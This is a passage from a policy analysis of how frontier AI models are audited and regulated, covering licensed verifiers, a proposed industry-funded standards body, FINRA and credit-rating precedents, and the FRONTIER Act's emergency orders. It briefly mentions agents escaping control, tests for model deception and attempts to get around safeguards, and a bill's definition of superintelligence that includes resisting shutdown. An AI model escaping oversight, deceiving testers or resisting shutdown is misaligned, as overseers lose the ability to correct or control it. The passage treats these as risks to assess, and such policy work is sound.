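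This is good evidence that an auditor can depend on a company for access and still contradict it. METR had done so once before, in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The case is weaker evidence about hired auditors in general, because Anthropic chose an organisation with a reputation to protect and other sources of money, and another company could choose an auditor with neither. Readers also have to take most of METR's reasoning on trust.

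Anthropic did not have to give any regulator the evidence it kept from the public. A licence could fix this by requiring the verifier to give the unredacted report to the authority that licensed it. Someone outside the company could then check the reasoning without revealing the developer's secrets to its competitors.

### Laws and bills on licensed verifiers

American legislators have started to write such rules, but most of the rules let developers ignore the verifiers. The table draws on the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues, who call the verifiers independent verification organisations (IVOs).

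| Measure | Who designates the assessor | Must developers get an assessment? | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law, September 2026) | California's Government Operations Agency | No | No required interval |
| California AB 1405 (law, September 2026) | The same agency keeps a register of AI auditors | No; the duty to register falls on auditors | No required interval |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law, May 2026) | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five verifiers | No | No required interval |
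| Illinois SB 315 (law, July 2026) | Nobody; the developer retains its own auditor | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | Every year |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill, July 2026) | US Commerce Department | Yes, for very large frontier developers | Every six months |

Under SB 813, would-be independent verification organisations (IVOs) need a state designation by 2028, which they earn by showing expertise, independence and documented methods for evaluating AI. AB 1405 requires auditors more generally to join the state's register by 2029. Buyers could confuse "registered with the State of California" with "designated by the State of California", although registration, unlike designation, need not reflect a judgement about the organisation's quality.

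Connecticut is running a pilot in which independent verification organizations (IVOs) assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets, so a company cannot choose an easier standard. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in civil cases, which gives it a reason to volunteer. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

Illinois requires large AI developers to hire auditors but does not license the auditors. According to the text quoted by Charnock and colleagues, a large developer must "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the relevant section, which also requires the developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The audit need only cover compliance, so the framework's adequacy may go unchecked. The law requires auditors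 to be "competent" and financially independent of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that designates them, so the developer will probably be the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

The FRONTIER Act is the most demanding of the five and the only one that is not law. It would license verifiers, require their use, and have the Commerce Department's testing centre develop evaluation standards. Congress could keep these provisions but remove the verifiers' role in weighing a model's benefits against its risks.

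A licence means little if nobody can withdraw it. In the comparison by Kalkar and colleagues, only the sixth measure, Ohio's pending HB 628, includes grounds for withdrawal, and Illinois issues no licences at all. Ohio's attorney general would issue the licences, and a verifier could lose its licence if something compromised its independence or its methods became obsolete. The second ground is especially sensible for AI, where a hard test may become useless within a year.

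Kalkar and colleagues would also withdraw the designation of a verifier that mishandled a company's confidential information. A law should do the same to a verifier that hides a serious finding. It should also state what happens to a verifier's earlier findings when it loses its licence. If they remain valid, a developer could keep relying for months on the work of a verifier the state had found unfit.

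The accord's auditors should be in place by the end of 2026, but these laws will take effect later, with the first compulsory audits in Illinois starting in 2028. For at least a year, developers and the auditors they hire will be working out what a normal audit looks like, and legislators may then find it easier to copy that practice than to change it.

### How much an audit can establish

Two audits can both end in "no serious problems found" even though one lasted only a week and the other gave auditors free access to the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. A level describes how much confidence an audit deserves rather than how safe the company is, so a high-level audit may well find that a company is dangerous.

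*AAL-1* matches the best practice of early 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines a particular system. The auditor can claim that the system behaved a certain way in testing, assuming the company's information was correct.

*AAL-2* requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The auditor can then make claims about how the company manages its risks, including risks from systems it uses only internally, and can support them with evidence beyond the company's word.

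At *AAL-3*, the auditor makes even fewer assumptions and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. The auditor can then make much stronger claims about the whole company, but still cannot rule out determined and well-hidden deception.

At *AAL-4*, the auditor could claim that it would have noticed if the company had deceived it about anything important. Rival companies or governments would probably want this level before they relied on each other's promises.

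Brundage and colleagues think every frontier developer should start at AAL-1 and the leading companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. They don't think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet. If a law required either level today, no auditor could honestly certify that a developer had met it.

METR's study of Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. Its access to internal data and staff looks like AAL-2, but it examined one question and depended on data that the company supplied. An official assessor could still use the levels if it assigned one to each finding and printed it beside that finding. A single level for the whole report could make a weakly supported finding seem as reliable as a well-supported one.

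### The case for a market of verifiers

Brundage and colleagues argue that with private auditors, the public would not have to rely entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. Events in 2026 give this some support. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, and METR published in August. The EU AI Office, despite its legal powers, was still sending OpenAI written questions about escaped agents in November. Private organisations can also pay more than a civil service and start new kinds of work without waiting for a minister's approval.

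Several verifiers can specialise in a way that one institute might find hard. SecureBio focuses on biology, for example, and METR on autonomous agents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations without the full range of skills could form consortia or subcontract parts of an audit. Competition should also encourage better tests, and a regulator could drop a weak verifier more easily than it could close a weak government office. But this only works if verifiers compete on accuracy. They may compete to please the developer instead if it chooses and pays them, so the law's rules for assigning and paying verifiers matter.

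Companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks. The objection that nobody outside an AI company could be trusted with its secrets is therefore weak, though a frontier developer's secrets may be worth more to a thief than most companies' secrets.

### The case against

Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the contractors those companies already use. METR put two and a half people on the Anthropic study and one on the OpenAI monitoring review. Six companies now want auditors by 31 December. Some of them will probably hire general consultancies that have to learn the subject on the job, or buy a much less thorough audit than METR's.

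METR also has links to most of the other bodies that might check its work. Its website lists past pilots with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, a partnership with UK AISI and technical help for the EU AI Office. It is reasonable for developers and governments to turn to people who know how to do the job. But if METR makes a mistake, the developer, the regulator and the public may all repeat it, and their agreement may look like independent confirmation.

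A related worry is that evaluators think like the people they evaluate. They come from the same social circles and schools of thought about AI risk, and Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce an ideological "monoculture". METR's dispute with Anthropic counts against the simplest version of this objection, that evaluators go easy on their friends. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration but changed its mind when it saw the data.

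An auditor can disagree with a developer's answers and still share its view of which questions matter. METR and Anthropic disagreed about the speed of AI research, but they agreed that it was the question to ask. Somebody who worried more about hospitals, schools or hiring might have spent those 11 weeks on something else. A government can deal with this by writing the questions into the mandate and by licensing some verifiers whose staff have never worked with a frontier developer. Those verifiers will be less skilled at first, so they should start with everyday harms, such as those in hospitals, where knowledge of the setting matters as much as knowledge of the model.

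The lack of settled methods is the hardest problem, because money and recruitment won't solve it quickly. METR's estimate could range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed one company's data, so two honest verifiers could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a developer had crossed a threshold of 2. A licence shows that a verifier is qualified, but it cannot make an immature method reliable, and the word "licensed" may lead the public to believe the method is reliable.

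Kalkar and colleagues recommend independent proficiency tests for verifiers, like those that forensic laboratories take. A government institute such as UK AISI could plant known faults in a model and its safeguards, give the same system to every applicant, and license those that find enough of the faults. It should repeat the test each year with new faults. A government could begin with a few licences for narrow tasks that such tests can measure, such as breaking a model's safeguards, and wait before licensing anyone to declare a whole company safe.

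## Choosing the issuer: an industry-funded body under government supervision

If developers can choose among several verifiers, some will look for the most lenient one. A single body that every developer had to use would remove that choice, although developers would still pay for it. American stockbrokers already fund such a body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). It is a private organisation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. In the summer of 2026, a "FINRA for AI" attracted support from rival AI companies and parts of the Trump administration.

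### The Hassabis proposal

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and was its chief executive at the time, published the best-known version on 14 July 2026. He stopped running Google's AI work in August and now chairs Google DeepMind, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a US standards body whose money would "likely mostly come from industry". It would need a lot of it to hire leading researchers and buy the computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis writes that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he promises an independent majority only in an interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He also says there that he hopes to have the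 body working before the end of the year.

The process would go roughly like this:

1. The body chooses capability tests and sets a threshold on them. Any model above it counts as frontier, whatever its country of origin and whether it is open or closed. Other models are exempt.
2. Developers voluntarily share each frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, and may look for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
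4. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to do well on them. In an emergency, it could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

"Up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model the day before release. A more serious problem is that a body funded by the companies that want to sell the models would apparently set the pass mark, a decision that belongs to the government.

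### What happened at the White House

Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft endorsed the proposal, and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions", as Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?*. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulating the technology, thought it better than direct government regulation. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called it "excellent", according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

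Some of this praise involved little commitment to the plan. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" but had proposed an international forum modelled on the nuclear watchdog. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the start. Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory, along with independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

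The administration was considering a similar plan. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal in July. Officials later circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

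Musk had changed his mind by then. He, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each told Trump they objected. They worried about who would run the body, and that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. He later signed the voluntary September accord, which Zuckerberg drafted, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026).

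Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a planned body that would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A Chinese account, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, adds that the body would probably not cover Meta and many open-source developers at first.

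The same account lists Beth Barnes, METR's founder, among the possible scientific advisers, though the organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes is well qualified, but a body that certifies auditors should not take advice on certification from the head of an auditor.

Without a public regulator above it, the planned authority would be an industry association with an official-sounding name.

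### How FINRA gets its authority

FINRA is a non-profit company in Delaware. Its power over brokers comes from federal law, which since 1983 has generally required them to join a self-regulatory organisation, as Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy explains in *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (Washington Examiner, 2026). More than 3,200 member firms fund FINRA through fees. It writes rules, inspects members and punishes those that break them.

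The SEC can approve, change or veto FINRA's rules, according to *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026). A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law generally requires brokers to join | Voluntary at first; later, a pass before US release |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly from industry |
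| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority, according to the Axios interview |
| Control of rules | SEC approves, changes or vetoes them | Federal oversight, but no named agency or veto |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None described |

The proposal therefore copies FINRA's funding in some detail but is vague about most of what makes FINRA's decisions binding and open to challenge. Congress would probably have to settle those details, and it may be slow to do so. It wrote self-regulation by stock exchanges into federal law in 1934 but didn't generally require brokers to join a self-regulatory body until 1983. Hassabis expects the equivalent step for AI to follow soon after the tests are shown to work.

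The government's role in regulating finance also grew over time. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door". After self-regulation fell short, Congress greatly expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, according to *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026). The government's role in an AI body might grow in the same way, and the body might gradually lose the speed that made it attractive.

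Even under this supervision, FINRA has a reputation for leniency. Kahn cites its former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, as saying that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. SLCG works for securities litigation firms, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it used public records that anyone can check.

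An AI body would be easier for its members to influence than FINRA is, because it might have only a handful of them. If six developers funded it equally, each would provide a sixth of the budget and, while membership was voluntary, could threaten to leave. Losing one average member would barely affect FINRA's budget. Hoefer, who supports the idea, would stop members from deciding which companies the body covers, and would make any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Steele argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that such bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

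### Whether a private body can block a release

Under the US Constitution, Congress generally cannot give a private group unsupervised power to coerce others. Courts have let private bodies help regulate an industry when public officials keep final authority. A body needs more supervision if it has more power to act against companies without their consent.

The leading recent case is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided in 2024. FINRA was trying to expel Alpine, a broker, through an expedited process that could have ended Alpine's securities business before the SEC considered whether expulsion was justified. The court concluded that FINRA probably could not expel a member this way until the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA and its power to investigate in place. FINRA then changed its rules, and in April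 2026 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to Hoefer.

Morgan makes a more sweeping objection, arguing that FINRA is unconstitutional because its staff enforce federal law without being appointed as the Constitution requires. Under the Appointments Clause, the president must appoint officials who hold significant federal power, usually with the Senate's consent, though Congress can allow simpler appointments for lesser officials. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, made this argument in a 2026 brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If judges accept it, more SEC review would not save FINRA, because the defect would be in how its officials got their jobs.

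An AI body could reduce this risk by copying the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. SEC commissioners appoint its members, who have been removable without cause since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, according to the Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025). But board members are easier for politicians to pressure when the government can remove them at will. This is a real drawback, given that the administration fired the director of its own AI testing centre within days.

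For AI, the constitutional problem depends on the legal effect of the body's findings. A private body can probably publish test results and recommend changes with little legal difficulty. But if a failed test automatically keeps a model off the market, the body can cost a company billions of dollars, much as FINRA can by expelling a broker. Frazier would therefore let such a decision take effect only after a prompt, independent review by a federal agency, with a fixed deadline and a designated court for appeals.

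Applying this to AI developers creates a safety problem that doesn't arise with brokers. Alpine could keep trading while the SEC considered its case, but a developer that released a dangerous model while waiting might do harm that no later ruling could undo. To prevent this, the law could require every frontier model to wait for a federal agency's decision. The private body would send its findings to the agency, which would have, say, 14 days to clear or block the release. Congress would then be imposing the delay, and a public official would be making the decision.

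Frazier would also divide the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the field. A body for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biology to the health department. The Commerce Department's testing centre would set minimum standards for all of them. Specialists might write better tests, but the same model can be good at both hacking and virology, so each body would need access to it, which would give spies more targets. There is also no obvious department to supervise assessments of loss of control.

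### The Council on Foreign Relations design

In July, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed a different division in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Vinh Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Elham Tabassi advised the US standards agency on AI. The three accept that a body like FINRA could work, but identify five problems its founders would have to solve.

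The most familiar concern is *funding*. Companies that fund their own evaluators have been compared to the bond issuers who paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Giving public members a majority on the board may not solve this problem, because they can develop their own conflicts of interest over time.

The body's secrets would be harder to handle than any FINRA deals with. Its early access to every frontier model would make it a prime target for espionage, and some of its findings would help attackers. If the intelligence agencies had too much control, the body could end up working for them, but if they were shut out, it might miss threats that only they know about.

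*Foreign acceptance* is doubtful because allies would hesitate to let an American industry-funded body set international standards. Kahn points out that a compulsory US test would apply to foreign developers who want American customers, and that other countries might come to rely on it, as many do on US drug approvals. But the test wouldn't cover a model that another government built for its own use.

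Each company currently decides whether to grant *access*, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. The body's *measurement* methods would be as immature as those of private verifiers, and its certificates would quickly go out of date.

Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to separate three jobs:

- *Specifications* define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for this work.
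- *Infrastructure* is the shared software and equipment for running tests. AI companies should pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium, so that different evaluators get comparable results.
- *Evaluation* means running the tests on actual models. Public-interest institutions should do it, for example by pairing RAND, which does classified research, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

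Each of the other problems has a separate remedy. Companies would commit money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally. The body would report results in three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer and classified details for the government. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats. The body would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and state openly that its early findings were provisional.

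The best part of the design is that companies don't fund the writing of the specifications. Whoever defines "safe" can decide many results before testing starts, and a public budget could cover this work because writing definitions costs far less than testing models. But the design is much less clear about who pays the evaluators. If companies do, evaluators still have a conflict of interest when they have to report a failure. Experiments with auditors in other industries suggest that who pays them affects what they report.

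Certifying processes has a weakness too, because a developer with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model. The body should report on both the developer's processes and the model itself. If its early findings are provisional, Congress should not yet let a failed test automatically block a release, though an agency could still act on a provisional finding when the possible harm is severe.

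### Whether only industry can do the work

Supporters of self-regulation reply that governments cannot match the companies' staff and computing power. Hoefer points out that an industry body could use members' fees to pay for evaluators and equipment, without waiting for Congress to approve a budget each year, and could update its tests faster than an agency can write rules. The chairman of the US derivatives regulator made a similar case at FINRA's 2026 conference, saying that FINRA supervises brokers more robustly than the SEC could alone (speech published by Mondo Visione). He may have been inclined to praise his hosts, but an organisation closer to daily trading plausibly notices problems sooner.

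Nguyen and colleagues concede much of this. They write that industry "can fund and staff most of what is missing", though it cannot act as its own neutral convener. They propose that companies lend engineers to build the shared testing tools, and that scholarships and stable careers produce evaluators who do not expect to work for a developer next.

The argument is weaker for staff than for computing power. UK AISI's record suggests that a state can hire capable testers if it pays for them, and Congress chose to give the American centre a small budget. But large-scale tests of the newest models may need more computing power than a public institute can afford, and the developers already have it.

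A body that needs the industry's money does not have to give the industry seats on its board. Congress could charge every frontier developer a compulsory fee, in proportion to what it spends on computing, and give the money to a body whose members a public authority appoints. No developer could then cut the budget by leaving. The three companies planning their own authority could adopt part of this now by committing several years' funding in advance and letting people they do not pay define what counts as a pass.

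## Giving the assessor legal standing and its findings legal effect

Anyone can publish an opinion about the risks of an AI model, but an assessor needs legal standing to demand a developer's documents, enter its offices or keep publishing when a minister objects. Its findings need legal effect if a court, a regulator or the developer has to act on them. A government can grant legal standing without legal effect, or the reverse. For example, credit ratings helped determine what American money market funds could buy when no regulator formally monitored the agencies that issued them.

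### Routes to legal standing

| Route | How fast | Powers it can carry | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial decision or executive order | Days to months | Staff, existing money, publishing, instructions to other departments | The minister or president, or a successor |
| Statute | Often a year or more | Demanding information, entering premises, publishing, fines | The legislature; in some countries, a court |
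| International resolution | Months | Reporting, publishing and asking for help | The body that passed it |
| Treaty | Years | Inspections in the countries that join | Each country, for itself, by leaving |
| Licence or designation | Months, once a statute exists | Whatever the statute gives licence holders | The licensing authority |
| Contract | Weeks | Whatever the developer agrees to | Either party, on the contract's terms |
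| Mention in another body's rule | The assessor need not do anything | None over developers, but findings gain legal effect | Each body that wrote such a rule |

A minister can set up an assessor quickly, as the British government did with UK AISI in 2023. But an executive decision mostly directs the government's own staff, and it cannot make a company hand over a model unless an existing law allows that. This route suits a government that needs testers this year and means to legislate later.

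A statute can do much more. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill on licensed verifiers, would require the largest developers to give their verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems. A developer that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw it.

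The developer would have to publish a redacted version within 30 days. If the Commerce Department or an attorney general thought the redactions went too far, the department would have another 30 days to rule on them. These rules would improve on the private contracts that METR and others have had to negotiate. But the bill doesn't let the verifier ask for that ruling, although the verifier knows best what is missing.

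A statute applies only to companies that meet its definitions. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a developer must have both $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years before it has to hire a licensed verifier. A research company could spend far more than that and still be exempt because it has nothing to sell yet.

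The security of a verifier's licence depends on the rules for revoking it. The comparison of verifier laws by Kalkar and colleagues lists such rules only for Ohio's bill, but the text of the FRONTIER Act has them too. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a licence if the verifier had lost its independence, departed seriously from its own plan or fallen behind the technology, or if a model it had passed turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In that last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which the developer failed to carry out.

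A UN resolution can create an assessment panel within months, but it gives the panel no power over a private company. A treaty can grant more power. Nuclear inspectors, for instance, enter plants under agreements that governments have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But such agreements take years to negotiate, and an AI treaty would do little if the United States or China stayed out.

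### How credit ratings became official

The last route in the table is the easiest to overlook, because an assessor can become official without applying for anything. The American credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, became official this way.

The SEC's net capital rule was meant to ensure that brokers could absorb losses, and it made them deduct part of the value of their securities when they calculated their capital. The deduction was smaller for safer bonds, so the SEC needed a simple way to identify them. In 1975 it chose bonds that a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had rated investment grade.

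According to the SEC's *Definition of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organization* (2005), the commission adopted the term solely for this calculation and still had not defined it 30 years later. Instead, its staff told firms it would raise no questions about ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch.

In 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, had already told banks to buy only bonds listed as investment grade in "recognized rating manuals". But in the 1970s SEC staff privately questioned whether the ratings were reliable and argued for using market prices instead, according to *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the SEC's archives. They also debated whether the SEC should endorse agencies that took money from the companies they rated, but the public paid little attention.

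Other rule-makers then copied the term. The SEC used it to limit what money market funds could buy and to let some companies file a shorter form when they sold bonds. Congress put it into a 1984 law on mortgage securities. The Education Department used it to judge whether colleges were financially sound enough to take part in student aid programmes. California used it in its rules on insurers' investments, and Canadian regulators used it too.

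Each of these bodies needed a measure of credit risk, and the SEC appeared to have approved one already. None had to decide whether a few private companies should have so much public power, because each was writing only its own rule.

By 1994 the SEC was worried that it had no definition of the term and no formal way to monitor the agencies it had recognised, so it asked for comments. According to the SEC (1997), most respondents wanted it to keep using the ratings and to set up a formal process for recognising agencies, but they generally opposed formal oversight. The commission proposed a definition in 1997 but never adopted it.

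Congress acted only after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company whose bonds the agencies had rated investment grade. The Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, passed 31 years after the agencies gained official status, set up a registration system and made the SEC publish its criteria for the first time.

In July 2008, during the mortgage crisis, the SEC asked in *References to Ratings of Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008) whether its rules had put an "official seal of approval" on ratings and made investors less careful. Two years later, section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act ordered federal agencies to remove their references to ratings and find other measures of creditworthiness. Treasury & Risk's *SEC Moves to Remove Credit Ratings* (2011) reports that the SEC voted unanimously to start doing so. The proposal covered the net capital rule, where the term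 "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" had first appeared.

Historians disagree about how much the 1975 rule mattered. Richard Sylla considers it a minor detail. Frank Partnoy argues that it gave the agencies a "regulatory license" that kept competitors out, so they could prosper even if their ratings gave investors very little information. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* contains evidence for both views. Moody's and Standard & Poor's already dominated the market in about 1970, so the rule did not create their position. But finance research has found that an agency quickly gains influence over companies' borrowing costs once the SEC recognises it. Only 10 of the about 150 agencies that existed before the crisis had SEC recognition.

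Removing the references did not reverse the effect either. In 2021, more than a decade after Dodd-Frank, the three agencies that the SEC's staff originally accepted still controlled roughly 85% of the market.

An AI assessor could become official in much the same way. An insurance regulator might offer better terms to developers with a report from a "recognised" evaluator, and a defence ministry and a few state legislatures might then copy the phrase. METR would be an obvious candidate, and it would have become official without anyone asking whether it should. Illinois's rule on "competent" auditors already comes close to repeating the SEC's mistake.

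Any rule that relies on an outside assessment should therefore name the authority that decides who qualifies as an assessor, state what the finding may be used for, and lapse after perhaps three years unless someone renews it. It should also require users of the assessment to make their own judgment. The SEC's rule for money market funds did this by treating a credit rating as a minimum and requiring the fund's adviser to judge the credit risk as well.

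### The ladder of legal effects

Lawmakers also have to decide what should happen when an assessor reports a problem. The weakest option is *advice only*, which is all the UN panel can give. Developers have little reason to lobby or threaten an assessor whose findings bind nobody, so it can be frank. But everyone may ignore the assessor, which may tempt it to use stronger language than its evidence supports.

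The second rung is a *duty on the government to reply*. Britain's Climate Change Committee, an expert body created by the Climate Change Act 2008, reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions, and ministers must respond by 15 October. The committee cannot force ministers to follow its advice, but if they set a five-year limit on emissions that differs from its recommendation, they must publish their reasons.

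This puts most of the pressure on the minister and encourages the committee to make practical recommendations, since officials have to answer them. Of the steps on the ladder, a duty to reply probably offers a new AI assessor the most benefit for the effort, because it requires no new power over companies. But it still depends on political support. The Conservative Party promised in October 2025 to repeal the whole Act.

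The third rung lets a company use a finding as *evidence in court*, as Connecticut's pilot will under the state's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). The pilot starts on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an AI auditing firm.

The court still decides the case, and opposing lawyers will look for mistakes, so the verifier has a reason to keep careful records. It also has a reason to be lenient, because only a pass is useful to the company that hired it.

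A *presumption of compliance* is stronger. A company that passes the assessment is treated as obeying the law unless someone proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems that meet official European standards. According to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), a draft of another Connecticut bill would have created a similar "safe harbor", giving businesses using AI some protection from the state's privacy and unfair trade laws if they followed approved guidelines. Applicants would have proposed the guidelines, subject to state approval and public comment.

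When a pass creates a legal presumption in the developer's favor, it is worth a lot of money, and an undeserved pass can make it harder for victims or regulators to win a case. The presumption should lapse when the developer materially changes the model, and a court should be able to set it aside if there is good evidence of harm. Governments should not offer a presumption for catastrophic risk until verifiers have shown that they can reliably find planted faults.

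On the fifth rung, a finding can *trigger an emergency order*, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. On the highest rung, a satisfactory finding is a *condition of release*. The bill from Gottheimer and Lawler would generally require a developer to carry out the National Security Agency's recommendations before releasing a model. Every day of testing then costs the developer money, and politicians may worry about falling behind other countries. The assessor also knows that the public will blame it for a disaster it failed to prevent, while few people will notice a useful product it delayed. These pressures push in opposite directions and may not cancel out.

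Even a complete ban would require an assessor. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would prohibit the release of superintelligence. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Someone would have to test for those abilities, and the result would determine whether a company could sell its model.

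### How the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would work

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill sets out this procedure:

1. A licensed verifier concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary may issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
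3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must reach a decision within 30 days of the request. A provisional order lasts no more than 45 days.
4. The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days, with written facts and reasons. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

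A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

The verifier reports the danger and an official who answers to the president decides how to respond, which is a sensible division. The Secretary could also act without a referral and could overrule the bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security.

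The bill has two weaknesses that Congress could easily fix. It requires the Secretary to explain an order but not a decision to ignore a verifier's warning. The Secretary should have to answer each referral in writing within, say, seven days, with a copy to Congress. The bill also requires a technical assessment before a final order only if the Secretary has already published methods for such assessments, so a Secretary who never published any could shut down a model without one.

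The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when the administration improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Officials might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as protecting trade secrets from China.

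The trigger gives the verifier conflicting incentives. It could lose its licence if it passed an unsafe model, so it has a reason to list every weakness it finds. But the developer chooses and pays it, and a referral could stop the developer's business within days. The easiest way to reconcile these incentives is to report a serious weakness but say that the danger is not "imminent", a word the bill barely defines.

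None of this is close to becoming law. Crowell & Moring counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, but if the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will expire and have to be reintroduced.

### Protection from dismissal

Strong powers are little use if a politician can fire the people who hold them. The usual protection is a fixed term and a rule that the government can remove the office-holder only *for cause*, meaning misconduct or neglect, and not for an unwelcome finding.

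Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

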